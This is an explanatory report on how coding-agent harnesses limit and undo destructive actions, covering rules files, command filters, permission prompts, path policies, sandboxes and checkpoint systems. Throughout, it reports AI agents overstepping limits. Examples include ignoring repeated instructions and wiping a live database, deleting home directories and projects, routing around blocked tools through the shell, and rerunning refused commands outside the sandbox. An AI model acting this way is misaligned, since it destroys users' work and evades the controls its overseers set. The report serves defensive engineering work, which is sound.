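Even a clear definition can miss damage. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares the project's original files with those present at the end of a run, and marks the run if any file has disappeared without a request. This check is easy to automate, but it counts deleting one file the same as deleting a thousand. It also doesn't cover anything outside the project, where the harm occurred in 42% of the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues.

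### Instructions

The easiest defence is to tell the agent what not to do, in the prompt or in a rules file that the harness loads at the start of each session. This failed in 56 of the 290 reports. Agents ignored the instruction in 38 of them, and one wrote afterwards that it gets focused on solving the problem and skips checking the rules. In 28 reports, the instruction was no longer in the text given to the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so harnesses shorten long sessions by replacing earlier parts with a summary, which can omit a rule. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model won't fix this.

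Agents can also ignore an instruction that has been repeated many times. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, a Japanese trade article, recounts how Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software conference SaaStr, told an agent on the coding platform Replit eleven times not to change anything. The agent decided that recreating the database tables was the cleanest fix for a problem, and destroyed more than 1,200 records in a live database.

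Rules files can also make an agent worse at its job. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested one on four coding agents, using a study design fixed before any of them ran. With the rules file, the share of hidden tests that Codex CLI passed at the final step fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It passed all of them with a neutral file, so the content of the rules caused the drop, not the presence of a file. The other three agents changed by less than 2.5 points. Instructions are still useful for describing what the user wants, but they don't block a command that the model issues.

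### Filters on command text

Before the harness passes a command to the shell, a filter compares the command's text with a list of patterns. A match can allow the command, block it or refer it to the user. The table lists the default filters that Zhong and colleagues found in six harnesses. The last column shows how each harness's built-in file tools treat files outside the project by default.

| Harness | Default rules for shell commands | Built-in tools, outside the project |
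|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Ask |
| Codex CLI | 120 | Ask before reading, refuse to write |
| OpenCode | 10 | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | Refuse |
| Cursor | None | Allow |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | Refuse |

The restrictions in the last column don't apply to the shell. If Gemini CLI's file tool blocks access to a file outside the project, the agent can try `cat` on the same file. If a harness blocks its own delete tool, the agent can run `rm`. Zhong and colleagues call this the shell loophole and found it in 77 reports. Filters on shell commands are meant to close it, and some are large, such as Copilot's, which has 5,600 lines of code.

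But filters inspect the text of a command, while the damage depends on its effects, a problem that appears in 52 reports. Filters can therefore miss destructive commands or flag harmless ones.

Many different commands can destroy the same data. A rule against `rm` does not cover `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that calls `os.remove`, nor does it cover emptying a file with `>`. When a command fails, an agent may try one of these alternatives without any bad intent, just as a programmer would, because it still has a task to finish. OpenAI says that misbehaviour in coding often comes from this eagerness to finish the task, including a tendency to treat anything not explicitly and clearly forbidden as allowed.

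Conversely, the same command text can have many effects. The command `make` runs the steps in the project's build file, and `python3 setup.py` runs whatever is in that script. Developers type such commands dozens of times a day, so a filter that blocked them would make the agent useless. Yet a build script can delete the source code or run a downloaded package that deletes something else. The same problem arises with variables, as in `rm -rf "$target"`, and with the links in the developer's test copy. In each case, the information that would reveal the harm is outside the command's text, in another file, in the shell's memory or on the disk.

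A more elaborate filter could read the build file, work out the variable and follow the links. This helps with simple cases, but Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no program can always determine from another program's text whether it will ever delete a certain file. Even when the filter can determine what a command will do, the answer can change before the command runs, since the agent's earlier commands may still be running.

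Filters also have simpler problems with parsing. A filter that allows `ls` has to detect that `ls && rm -rf src` contains a second command. The reports include commands joined with `&&`, semicolons and pipes, and commands nested inside other commands. Some attackers used allowed programs to write files or run arbitrary code just by choosing the right arguments.

Filters are still useful against simple mistakes. One agent in the study tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads an unquoted `~` as that directory. A rule that blocks recursive deletion of `~`, `/` or `/*` would catch this kind of mistake, because an agent that makes one isn't trying to disguise the command and usually writes it in its most common form. Checking a command against a few hundred patterns takes almost no time, and the filter blocks the command before it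 does any harm. Collections of public reports understate this benefit, since people rarely report disasters that a filter prevented. But it is dangerous to assume that a command is safe because no rule matched it.

### Asking the user

If a program can't judge a command, the harness can ask the user. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned off the prompts, a setting often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide.

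Zhong and colleagues show a typical permission prompt from Codex. Asked to replace one word in one file, Codex proposed a script that checked that the file existed, replaced the word with `sed -i`, and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting would let the agent edit any file this way without asking. Allowing only the exact script would be pointless, since the agent is unlikely to write the same script again.

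@IT reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are presumably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic recruited 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each person's session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) stopped it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

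Anthropic's "auto mode" blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Its classifier checks each tool call for signs of mass deletion, leaked data or malicious code. If a call passes, auto mode runs it without asking the user. If the classifier blocks a call, the agent has to find another way, and auto mode asks the user only if the agent keeps trying. Anthropic made this mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026.

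The result is impressive, but the company was testing its own product, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous. The classifier still let 116 of them through. The experiment also doesn't measure how often people or the classifier would catch a command like `make` when the danger is three files away.

*The Agentic Blast Radius* argues that users caused much of the trouble by removing such protections, and that every reported deletion by GPT-5.6 Sol occurred in full-access mode. That fits the 80 reports in which users had switched the questions off. But we can't tell how many deletions the protections would have prevented, because we don't know how many people use each mode. Strict rules can also lead users to choose full access. One Cursor user disabled the delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

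### Rules on file paths

A rule can also apply to the file instead of the command. YoloFS, a Linux filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, sits between the agent's commands and the real filesystem, so every attempt to open, change or delete a file passes through it. The kernel then has the actual path and operation, so the rule applies whether the request came from `rm`, Python or a script deep inside a build.

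Each path can have one of five policies:

- `allow` permits everything.
- `write-ask` permits reading and running files but asks before a change.
- `read-only` permits reading and running files and refuses changes.
- `ask` asks before any access.
- `deny` refuses any access.

A path without its own policy inherits one from the nearest directory above it that has one. A user, Ana, might set her home directory to `ask`, her project `/home/ana/shop` to `allow`, and the password file inside the project to `deny`. If a build script then tries to delete something in `/home/ana/Documents`, the kernel pauses the script and Ana sees the path, the operation and the process name. She can allow or deny this one access, or set a rule for the future. If she doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the access. The agent cannot answer for her or change the rules.

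This approach prompts the user when a command tries to access a location they haven't already made a decision about. With a filter, the user has to predict from the command's text what it will touch. The rules don't have to be complete at the start, which matters because an agent often has legitimate reasons to use files outside the project, such as a package manager's shared directories.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether such questions would get in the way of normal work. They created 112 small tasks, each a single file operation such as copying, appending or searching. The files were inside the project, outside it or behind a symbolic link. An automatic driver played the user and always chose "allow", and also "don't ask again" where the harness offered it. After each task, a program checked whether the files were correct. In the table, "interactions" means the average number of times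 per task that the agent needed an answer from the user.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Interactions, all tasks | Interactions, tasks inside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

With YoloFS, Claude Code needed fewer than half as many answers from the user and completed about one more task. Nearly all of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS required no user input. Outside the project the difference was small, 0.9 interactions compared with 1.1. Codex did just as well overall by running commands in a sandbox first and prompting the user only when one had to run outside it. However, it needed more attempts, averaging 1.8 tool calls per task compared with 1.1 for YoloFS.

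The experiment measures inconvenience, not safety. Its simulated user approved every request, so it can't show whether a real user would refuse a harmful one. It also tested single operations, which are much simpler than a long coding session. People plausibly judge "delete `/home/ana/Documents`" better than a 330-character script, the longest Codex produced for these tasks, but the human detection rates in Anthropic's experiment are a reason to want evidence for that too.

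Path rules also offer little protection in the directory where the agent does most of its work. Ana's project is set to `allow`, so a command that deletes all of `/home/ana/shop` prompts her only when it reaches the password file. Changing the policy to `write-ask` would bring back the stream of prompts. YoloFS addresses this by holding all changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, which is recovery rather than permission. Because YoloFS's rules cover only files, they do not apply when the agent kills a database server or sends a deletion request to a cloud provider.

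## What does a sandbox stop, and what does it leave exposed?

YoloFS can pause a command and ask the user about a path. A sandbox normally just refuses, following limits that someone set before the command started. Like the rules in YoloFS, these limits apply whichever program makes the change. How much a sandbox stops depends on its type, and three commands bring out the differences:

- `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file it can reach
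- `dd if=image.iso of=/dev/sda`, which overwrites the start of a disk
- a script that keeps starting copies of itself

### Path restrictions on a process

The lightest sandboxes run the command directly on the user's machine and limit which files it can change. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, is one way to do this. Before the command starts, a launcher gives the kernel a list of directories and the operations allowed in each. The kernel then checks every attempt by the command or its child processes to open, create, rename or delete a file. Zhong and colleagues note that a running process can add restrictions but cannot remove any. Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, works similarly, using rules from a written profile.

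Bubblewrap, a Linux program, gives the command a different view of the file tree. It uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares. Harnesses typically use it to make most of the file tree read-only and the project directory writable.

Suppose Ana's agent can write only to `/home/ana/shop`. If it runs `rm -rf /*`, the kernel blocks the deletions in `/bin` and `/etc`. Under Bubblewrap, the error message is "Read-only file system". `rm` continues after each error and deletes the files in `/home/ana/shop`. Ana's machine still works, but she has lost the project, which may be the only thing on it that she can't reinstall.

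The raw write fails because `/dev/sda` is outside the writable directories, and Bubblewrap is often set up to give the command a minimal `/dev` without any disks. Even without the sandbox, an ordinary account could not have opened the disk. The command may still appear to run as root. On Linux, a command sandboxed by the Cursor code editor sees its user ID as 0, which is root's, according to the editor's documentation page *Run Modes*. But it has root's powers only inside its own namespace, so the kernel still denies it access to the disk.

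These path rules don't stop the runaway script. Its processes count toward the limit for Ana's account on the real machine, and once they reach that limit, she may be unable to open a terminal to kill them. A separate limit on the number of processes would prevent this.

In kernel versions up to 2025, Landlock's rules also did not cover changes to permissions or ownership, so a sandbox built on Landlock alone would let an agent use `chmod -R 000` to damage Ana's whole home directory without deleting anything. Bubblewrap's read-only view blocks that command outside the project.

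In many harnesses, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic says that Claude Code's file tools, hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) and local servers that supply extra tools run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore describes the shell sandbox as insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper based on Seatbelt or Bubblewrap.

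### Containers

Namespaces normally give a container its own process list and network as well as its own file tree. The tools inside the container come from an image, which is a read-only template. A writable layer sits on top of the image and starts out empty. When a command deletes a file that came from the image, the kernel hides the file by adding a marker to the writable layer, and the image doesn't change.

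If the agent is root in the container, `rm -rf /*` deletes nearly everything it finds and leaves the container useless. A new container from the same image restores all the tools. But if the user has shared a project directory with the container, `rm` deletes the real files in it. It then reports "Device or resource busy" for the empty directory, because the kernel won't remove a directory where something is mounted. Someone who sees only that error might think the files survived.

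Two further protections apply to the raw write. Linux divides root's powers into about 40 capabilities, and Docker, the best-known container software, withholds most of them by default, including the one needed to mount a disk. Docker also leaves the host's disks out of the container's `/dev`. If `/dev/sda` doesn't exist, `dd` creates an ordinary file with that name and writes the image into it until the small in-memory filesystem that holds `/dev` is full. Root can create a real device entry with `mknod`, which Docker permits, but a device rule makes the kernel refuse to open it.

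The kernel can also limit how many processes a container starts and how much memory and processor time they use. Docker sets none of these limits by default. Unless the user or the host's service manager sets one, a script in the container can exhaust the host's memory or process IDs, which affects every program on the machine. With `--pids-limit 200`, the container's 201st process fails to start and the host keeps working.

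### User-space kernels and microVMs

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between a container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls (the requests that programs make to a kernel), handles them itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. It also builds its own `/proc`, so a search through all files, like the `grep` that crashed a kernel on DeepSeek's platform, doesn't read the host's kernel data.

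Deleting files works much as it does in other containers, and gVisor passes deletions in shared directories on to the host. The raw write can't reach a physical disk because gVisor has no driver for one. The script's processes appear in gVisor's own process table, but they use the host's memory and processors, so the sandbox as a whole still needs limits on both.

A microVM is a virtual machine with only a few simulated devices, which lets it start quickly. Amazon's Firecracker is a widely used program for running microVMs, and *DeltaBox* is built on it. Each microVM runs its own full Linux kernel. The microVM's disk, usually called `/dev/vda`, is typically a large file on the host.

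If an agent with root access in a Firecracker microVM uses `dd` to overwrite `/dev/vda`, its virtual disk, the guest kernel allows it, as it would on a physical machine. Firecracker writes the data to the file on the host that stores the disk's contents. The virtual disk is ruined and the microVM probably won't start again, but the host's own filesystem is unharmed because the write can't go beyond that file. If the operator had connected a real partition instead of a file, `dd` would have overwritten the partition.

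A runaway script in a microVM can fill the guest's process table or memory. The host gives the microVM only a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of virtual processors, so other machines keep running, perhaps a little more slowly. The agent may no longer be able to start a shell, but an external controller can shut the microVM down.

| Sandbox | Deletion from the root | Raw disk write | Runaway processes |
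|---|---|---|---|
| Path restrictions | Refused, except in writable directories | Refused | Succeed on the host, up to the account's limit |
| Container | Succeeds inside and in writable shared directories | No disk present, or refused | Can affect the host if nobody sets a limit |
| gVisor | Succeeds inside and in writable shared directories | No disk to write to | Use the host's memory if nobody sets a limit |
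| MicroVM | Succeeds inside and in writable shared directories | Succeeds on the virtual disk | Stay within the machine's fixed resources |

Anthropic's guide rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation, mainly because it has its own kernel. Isolation has sometimes failed in practice, so backups are worth keeping even with a strong boundary.

### Settings that reopen the boundary

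Accidental damage to the host usually doesn't require a flaw in the sandbox, because the user has often given the agent access to something outside it.

Sandboxes most commonly expose host files through a bind mount, which makes a host directory appear inside the sandbox. The agent works on the original files, so deleting one inside the sandbox also deletes it on the host. Host files that aren't mounted don't exist inside the sandbox, according to the documentation for workmux, a tool that runs agents in containers and virtual machines. The damage is therefore limited to what is mounted. Mounting the whole home directory is convenient because it gives the agent all the user's settings and caches, but it also exposes everything in that directory to a stray `rm`. A read-only mount is enough for files that the agent only needs to read.

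A sandbox can also allow writes to a directory that the user didn't name. Git lets a developer add working copies of a project, called linked worktrees, which share the main copy's history. When an agent works in a linked worktree, Claude Code's sandbox allows most writes to the main copy's `.git` directory, because `git commit` requires them. The agent can therefore damage the history that all the copies share.

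Docker's `--privileged` option removes most of a container's protections against raw writes, because it grants every capability and exposes the host's devices. People use it to reach special hardware or to run Docker inside a container. If the host's disk is called `/dev/sda`, running the example `dd` command in a privileged container overwrites it.

Anthropic warns that allowing the file `/var/run/docker.sock` through the sandbox effectively gives access to the host. Programs use this file to send requests to the Docker service, which normally runs as root on the host and will start a container with any host directory mounted in it. A routine command can also do damage. An agent that wants to free disk space might run `docker system prune -a`, which removes the stopped containers and unused images of every project on the machine.

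This is a realistic problem because `docker` doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests excluding particular Docker commands from the sandbox, which then run with the user's full access. If the exclusion covers `docker compose`, which starts containers according to a file in the project, the agent can write that file and then run the command outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore advises excluding as few commands as possible.

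Credentials extend the agent's reach beyond the machine. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer, including files with passwords and access keys. A command with the key to a cloud account can delete a database there if it can connect to the provider. The sandbox may block that connection, but the list of allowed sites is sometimes broad. Cursor's default list for sandboxed commands includes `*.googleapis.com`, the domain that Google Cloud's control interfaces use.

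Some sandboxes hide the credential from the command. In Claude Code, a user can replace a key with a placeholder, and a program outside the sandbox inserts the real key when a request goes to an approved site. This protects the key from theft, but a request to delete a database would still carry the real key and succeed. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available only while it sets up the container and removes them before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent then can't use them at all, unless the setup left a copy behind. A user can also give the agent a key that doesn't permit deletion.

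### Current defaults

Zhong and colleagues compared the shell sandboxes of six harnesses. The table summarizes the makers' 2026 documentation for four of them, including Microsoft's *Secure AI-assisted development in VS Code*. The table's description of the VS Code mechanism comes from Zhong and colleagues.

| Harness | Shell sandbox by default | Mechanism on Linux | Network access inside the sandbox by default |
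|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Bubblewrap | New sites need approval |
| Codex | On | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Off |
| Cursor | On for commands that can work in it | Landlock, or Bubblewrap as a fallback | A built-in list of sites |
| VS Code Copilot | Off | Bubblewrap | On |

The documentation matches Zhong and colleagues' account of which sandboxes are on, and differs only on Codex's mechanism, which they give as Landlock. That was correct in November 2025, when *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a combination of Landlock and seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks selected system calls. OpenAI says Codex switched to Bubblewrap in version 0.115. Of the other two harnesses, Zhong and colleagues report that Gemini CLI offers a Docker sandbox that users have to turn on and OpenCode has none.

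Newer tools also differ on whether to turn sandboxing on by default. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal by default, while OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, leaves its sandbox off. OpenClaw describes the sandbox as a way to limit damage "when the model does something dumb".

A user may also believe that a sandbox is on when it isn't. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start because a program is missing or the system doesn't support it, Claude Code runs commands without one by default. This happens on Windows unless the user runs Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead. GitHub's Copilot app is stricter in at least one case. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, a command fails if Windows can't enforce the user's block on a path. The simplest check is to have the agent try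 to create a harmless file outside the permitted directories and see whether it fails.

The harnesses also protect different files inside the project. Codex makes the project's `.git` directory read-only, so `rm -rf` can delete the source files but not the history. Claude Code and Cursor protect only parts of `.git`, such as its settings and the hooks that Git runs automatically, mainly to stop a command from planting code there that later runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code leaves the committed history writable, so the agent can make commits but can also destroy existing ones.

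On startup, Codex recommends read-only access if the folder isn't under version control. This is sensible because the folder may have no earlier version to restore.

Turning on a sandbox can leave a project less protected than before. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt because the sandbox is meant to contain them. These commands can change project files even when the user has chosen to approve every edit made by the file tools. Claude Code still checks `rm` commands that it recognises as targeting a critical path, but it doesn't do the same for an ordinary script that empties a source directory.

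### Blocked work and second attempts

Sandboxes also stop commands that the user wants to run. Zhong and colleagues found that the sandbox didn't suit the task in 41 of their 290 reports. Some sandboxes were too strict and blocked test suites, project builds or access to a graphics processor. Others were too loose, and agents deleted project files they could write to or leaked credentials they could read. Zhong and colleagues don't say how many of the 41 were in each group.

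Anthropic's troubleshooting advice lists ordinary tasks that the sandbox blocks. On Linux, a sandboxed command can't connect directly to a database or test server running outside the sandbox on the same machine. Most database drivers also can't reach remote servers, even approved ones, because they don't use the proxy that carries the sandbox's network traffic. The test tool Jest may hang because it uses a file-watching program that doesn't work in the sandbox.

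Letting the user widen the sandbox's limits during a task would help, but the mechanisms make this difficult. Docker and Bubblewrap build the file view when the sandbox starts, so adding a directory normally means restarting it. Landlock can't relax its rules for a running process. Many harnesses therefore offer to rerun the failed command without a sandbox.

Suppose Ana's agent tries to delete `/home/ana/shop-old`, just outside the project, and Claude Code's sandbox refuses. Claude can send the same command again with the parameter `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. What happens next depends on Ana's settings:

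- In the manual mode, she gets a prompt labelled "Bash command (unsandboxed)".
- In auto mode, a classifier decides.
- In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs without a prompt.
- If she has a rule that always allows this command, the rule also approves the second attempt. She may have created it when she assumed that the sandbox would contain the command.

Cursor also has a classifier review the second attempt. If the classifier refuses and the agent still considers the action right, Cursor shows the user a prompt. Codex asks the user by default, or a reviewer agent if the user has set one up. If that review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

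This shortcut replaces a firm boundary with another approval question, the kind that most testers in Anthropic's experiment got wrong. The question also comes at a bad moment, when the agent has just reported that it can't continue without more access. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated prompts of this kind push users to switch the sandbox off.

Claude Code users can disable the second attempt by turning on strict sandbox mode, though commands they have excluded from the sandbox still run outside it. Strict mode suits people who know which directories and sites a task needs and can allow access to them in advance. Other users will see more commands fail. Granting access to one more directory is nearly always safer than running a command with full access, because the rest of the machine stays protected.

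### Disposable environments

A sandbox limits how far damage spreads, but it doesn't preserve what is inside. In the microVM example, the host was unharmed and everything on the virtual disk was gone. Whether the loss matters depends on what the disk held.

Many systems treat the sandbox as disposable. In the usual cycle Guo and colleagues describe, the harness creates a container from an image with the necessary software, runs the agent's commands in it and removes it when the task ends. If a command destroys the container during the task, the harness can create another. *DeltaBox* reports that preparing a fresh Docker container or restoring a microVM takes between hundreds of milliseconds and a few seconds. A person who does this once would hardly notice the delay, but it is slow for a training system that does it thousands of times.

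Discarding and rebuilding the sandbox is enough when nothing inside it is valuable. In an automated test run, for example, the code is already in a repository and the only output is a pass or a fail. Rebuilding is also enough for a training exercise that the agent can attempt again.

Replacing a damaged sandbox with a new one isn't enough once the agent has spent an hour on a task, because the new sandbox contains none of that work. Rerunning the earlier commands might recreate the work, but that takes time and can give a different result, for instance if a package has changed since the first download. It would also repeat the destructive command unless someone removes that command first.

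What a sandbox protects also depends on whether Ana mounts her project from the host or copies it in. If she mounts it, her work survives when she discards the sandbox, but deleting a file inside the sandbox also deletes her real file. If she copies it in, the agent can't damage her original, but new work exists only in the sandbox and is lost when she discards it.

Regularly copying finished work out of the sandbox, for example by pushing commits to a remote repository, limits the loss to what the agent has done since the last push. Pushing commits protects only the files that Git tracks. Recovering installed packages, databases and running programs requires saving the sandbox's state before the damage happens.

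## What does each kind of checkpoint save, and at what cost?

Some checkpoints save only the files that a harness has edited with its own tools, while others save an entire virtual machine, including its memory. Wider coverage usually takes more time and storage. The extra time and storage matter because agents run hundreds of commands in a session, and any of them might be destructive.

### Edit tracking

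Claude Code's file checkpointing has the narrowest coverage. The harness saves a file's old contents before the built-in Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool changes it. Rewinding restores those contents and deletes any files the tools created, but it does not rewind the conversation. Developers who build agents with the Agent SDK have to turn the feature on, according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*. Checkpointing adds little overhead because the harness copies only the files it edits.

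Because these checkpoints leave out changes made by shell commands, they miss nearly all deletions. None of the three tools can delete a file, so an agent normally uses `rm` or a similar command. A rewind can then restore the file only if one of the tools had already edited it during the session. Similarly, if the agent adds a library to the project's settings with Edit and then installs it from the shell, a rewind removes the line from the settings but leaves the library installed.

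In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks done in a terminal. Shell commands made up 60.4% of the tool calls. Many of these commands only read files, but edit tracking would miss any changes the others made.

### Shadow Git repositories

A shadow repository is a second Git repository that a harness keeps for its own checkpoints, separate from the project's history. Git stores identical file contents only once, so an unchanged file takes up almost no extra space in the next checkpoint. Git must still scan the project for changes at each checkpoint, which is slow for large projects.

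Nous Research's Hermes keeps one shadow repository for all projects. It takes a checkpoint before it edits a file and before any command on its list of destructive commands. The feature is now off by default because, Nous Research explains, most users never roll back and the storage adds up. Once a user turns it on, these limits apply by default:

- 20 checkpoints per project
- 500 MB for the whole repository
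- 10 MB per file, with larger files left out
- 50,000 files per directory, with larger directories skipped entirely

Hermes also leaves out directories such as `node_modules` and `.venv`, which hold installed packages, and it never takes a checkpoint of the user's whole home directory. Suppose Ana's agent runs `rm -rf /home/ana/shop`. Hermes detects `rm` and saves the project first, so she can restore her source code. But she has to reinstall the packages, and if the project contained a 40 MB database file, it is lost.

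Hermes takes at most one checkpoint per directory in each turn of the conversation. If an agent writes ten new files and then deletes the whole directory in the same turn, the only checkpoint from that turn predates the new files, so a rollback restores the project without them. Hermes also runs commands such as `rm` even if the checkpoint fails.

By default, `/rollback` protects the user's own edits by skipping any file whose contents differ from what Hermes's edit tools last wrote. It therefore also skips files that the agent changed with a shell command such as `sed -i`. Undoing such a command may require the `--all` option, which also overwrites the user's edits.

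The feature doesn't work when Hermes runs commands in a container, because the file paths then belong to the container, not the host. A user who follows the usual advice and sandboxes the agent this way gets no new checkpoints from Hermes.

Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, uses a shadow repository more liberally. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe to Resume?* that it takes checkpoints by default, after terminal commands as well as file edits, with no default limit on how many it keeps. It saves all workspace files, including those the project's own Git repository doesn't track. Neither Cline nor Hermes saves running programs or files outside the project.

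### How copy-on-write preserves a deleted file

Copying a large project before every command would be slow and would soon fill the disk. Fast checkpoints mostly rely on copy-on-write, which leaves the old data where it is and writes changes somewhere else, so taking a checkpoint copies almost nothing. How much time and disk space the checkpoint takes up later depends on how much data changes.

Suppose Ana's project contains `orders.csv`. The system takes a checkpoint, and then the agent runs `rm orders.csv`. How the file can survive depends on which part of the system does the copy-on-write.

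OverlayFS is the Linux filesystem that Docker commonly uses to put a container's writable layer on top of its image. To take a checkpoint, the system makes the writable layer read-only and puts an empty one above it. Running `rm orders.csv` then only adds a marker, called a whiteout, to the new layer. The kernel searches from the top down, so it finds the whiteout before the file's contents, which stay in a lower layer. A rollback removes the top layer and the whiteout with it. It can't recover a file that the agent created after the checkpoint, because that file exists only in the top layer and `rm` deletes it from there.

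OverlayFS copies an old file into the top layer before the first change to it, so changing one line of a huge file means copying the whole file. Renaming a file also requires a full copy, as Zhong and colleagues point out. Standard OverlayFS fixes its layers when it is mounted, so adding a layer means unmounting it first, which isn't possible while the agent has files open. Lookups slow down as the number of layers grows, and in a test by Zhong and colleagues, the list of layers became too long for the kernel at about 50 snapshots.

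ZFS and Btrfs are filesystems that use copy-on-write for their own blocks. They arrange all files and directories in a tree, and a snapshot keeps a reference to the top of that tree. When the agent deletes `orders.csv`, the filesystem writes a new version of the directory without that name, and new versions of the blocks that lead to it. The snapshot still refers to the old directory, which still refers to the file, so the filesystem keeps the file's blocks. A rollback restores the file by making the old tree current again. Because the filesystem keeps those blocks, deleting files doesn't free any space while a snapshot contains them.

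Wu, Chang and colleagues found that a ZFS snapshot took at most about 22 ms, even after a program had changed 100 MB of data or created 1,000 files. The main obstacle is that the user's files must already be on ZFS or Btrfs, and most people would have to move theirs. Rolling back the whole filesystem also discards everything the user has changed since the snapshot, including work unrelated to the agent.

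A virtual-machine snapshot works beneath the guest's filesystem. The host stops changing the file that holds the virtual disk and sends new writes to a second file, which a rollback discards. When the guest runs `rm orders.csv`, the host receives writes to a few numbered blocks that hold the directory and the record of free space. The host doesn't need to interpret the guest's filesystem, so the snapshot can also undo a `dd` or `mkfs` on the virtual disk. Either command could destroy OverlayFS layers or ZFS snapshots stored on that disk.

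When the host restores a guest's disk, it also has to restart the guest or restore its memory from the same moment as the disk. Otherwise, the guest's kernel would soon write outdated data from memory over the restored files. Firecracker's snapshots save the memory but not the disk, so an operator has to take a matching disk snapshot separately.

### Staging in YoloFS

Ordinary snapshots save a copy of the past while the agent changes the real files. YoloFS instead holds the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, using three structures:

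- The file store is a plain directory that holds the contents of every file the agent has created or changed, under a number instead of a name.
- The override tree, which the kernel keeps in memory, records where to find the contents of each changed path. A path can point to a numbered file in the store, to a file in its original location, or to nothing.
- The journal is a file on disk to which the kernel adds a record whenever the override tree changes.

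In this example, the agent makes three changes to Ana's project:

| Agent's action | Override tree | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Edits `cart.py` | `cart.py` points to stored file 1 | Stage |
| Deletes `orders.csv` | `orders.csv` points to nothing | Delete |
| Renames `docs` to `manual` | `manual` points to the original `docs`, and `docs` points to nothing | Rename |

The agent now has an edited `cart.py`, no `orders.csv` and a directory called `manual`. On Ana's disk, all three originals are unchanged. YoloFS copied `cart.py` when the agent opened it for writing. It copied nothing for the deletion or the renaming, however large the files were.

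By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by adding a marker to the journal, which starts a new generation. If the agent edits `cart.py` again in a later generation, YoloFS writes the new version to stored file 2 and keeps file 1. To restore the state before the deletion, a helper program replays the journal up to the marker for that point, rebuilds the override tree from those records and passes it to the kernel. `orders.csv` reappears because the deletion never removed it from the disk.

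Going back adds another marker to the journal and erases nothing, so the agent can return to the later state if going back was a mistake. A ZFS rollback, by contrast, discards everything after the chosen snapshot.

At the end of the session, the program shows Ana the combined changes. She can commit them to her real files, abort them, or leave them for later. The agent can go back to earlier snapshots but can't commit or abort, because the kernel rejects those requests from any process inside the YoloFS view. A destructive command therefore can't change Ana's real files through YoloFS until she commits its effects.

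Zhong and colleagues measured little overhead from YoloFS. When they read and wrote a 1 GB staged file, speeds were within 2% of ext4, the filesystem underneath, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. They also set up a copy of the Linux kernel's source code, applied a series of patches and rebuilt it after each one. YoloFS took about as long as ext4, plus 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. File access didn't slow down as snapshots accumulated, because the kernel checks only the current override tree.

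### Restoring files and memory together

YoloFS, ZFS and OverlayFS don't save running programs, so a rollback can leave files and memory inconsistent. For example, an agent might start a database server and then convert the server's data files to a new format. If the user rolls back the files while the server is running, the server may write new-format data into old-format files. Restoring only the program's memory is just as risky, because the program resumes from an earlier state while its files have since changed.

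Even without a server, a terminal session contains a lot of state that isn't in any file. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), which describes a checkpoint system from Columbia University, mentions background jobs, the shell's context and activated environments. Activating a Python environment changes settings in the current shell so that `python` starts a particular version. A new shell doesn't have those settings, even if every file is intact.

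Wu, Chang and colleagues tested how much this matters on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had completed. They caused one crash at a random point in each task. In one version of the test they then replayed the agent's recorded commands, and in the other a live model continued the task.

| What they restored | Tasks completed, recorded commands | Tasks completed, live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
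| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing, restarted from the beginning | 100% | 100% |

A live model did better than the recorded commands when only the conversation was restored, presumably because it could rebuild some of what was missing, but it did worse when the files were restored too. Wu, Chang and colleagues explain that a model may notice the missing programs and try to fix the problem, which takes the environment further from its original state. Restarting always worked but made the typical task take 1.55 to 1.81 times as long.

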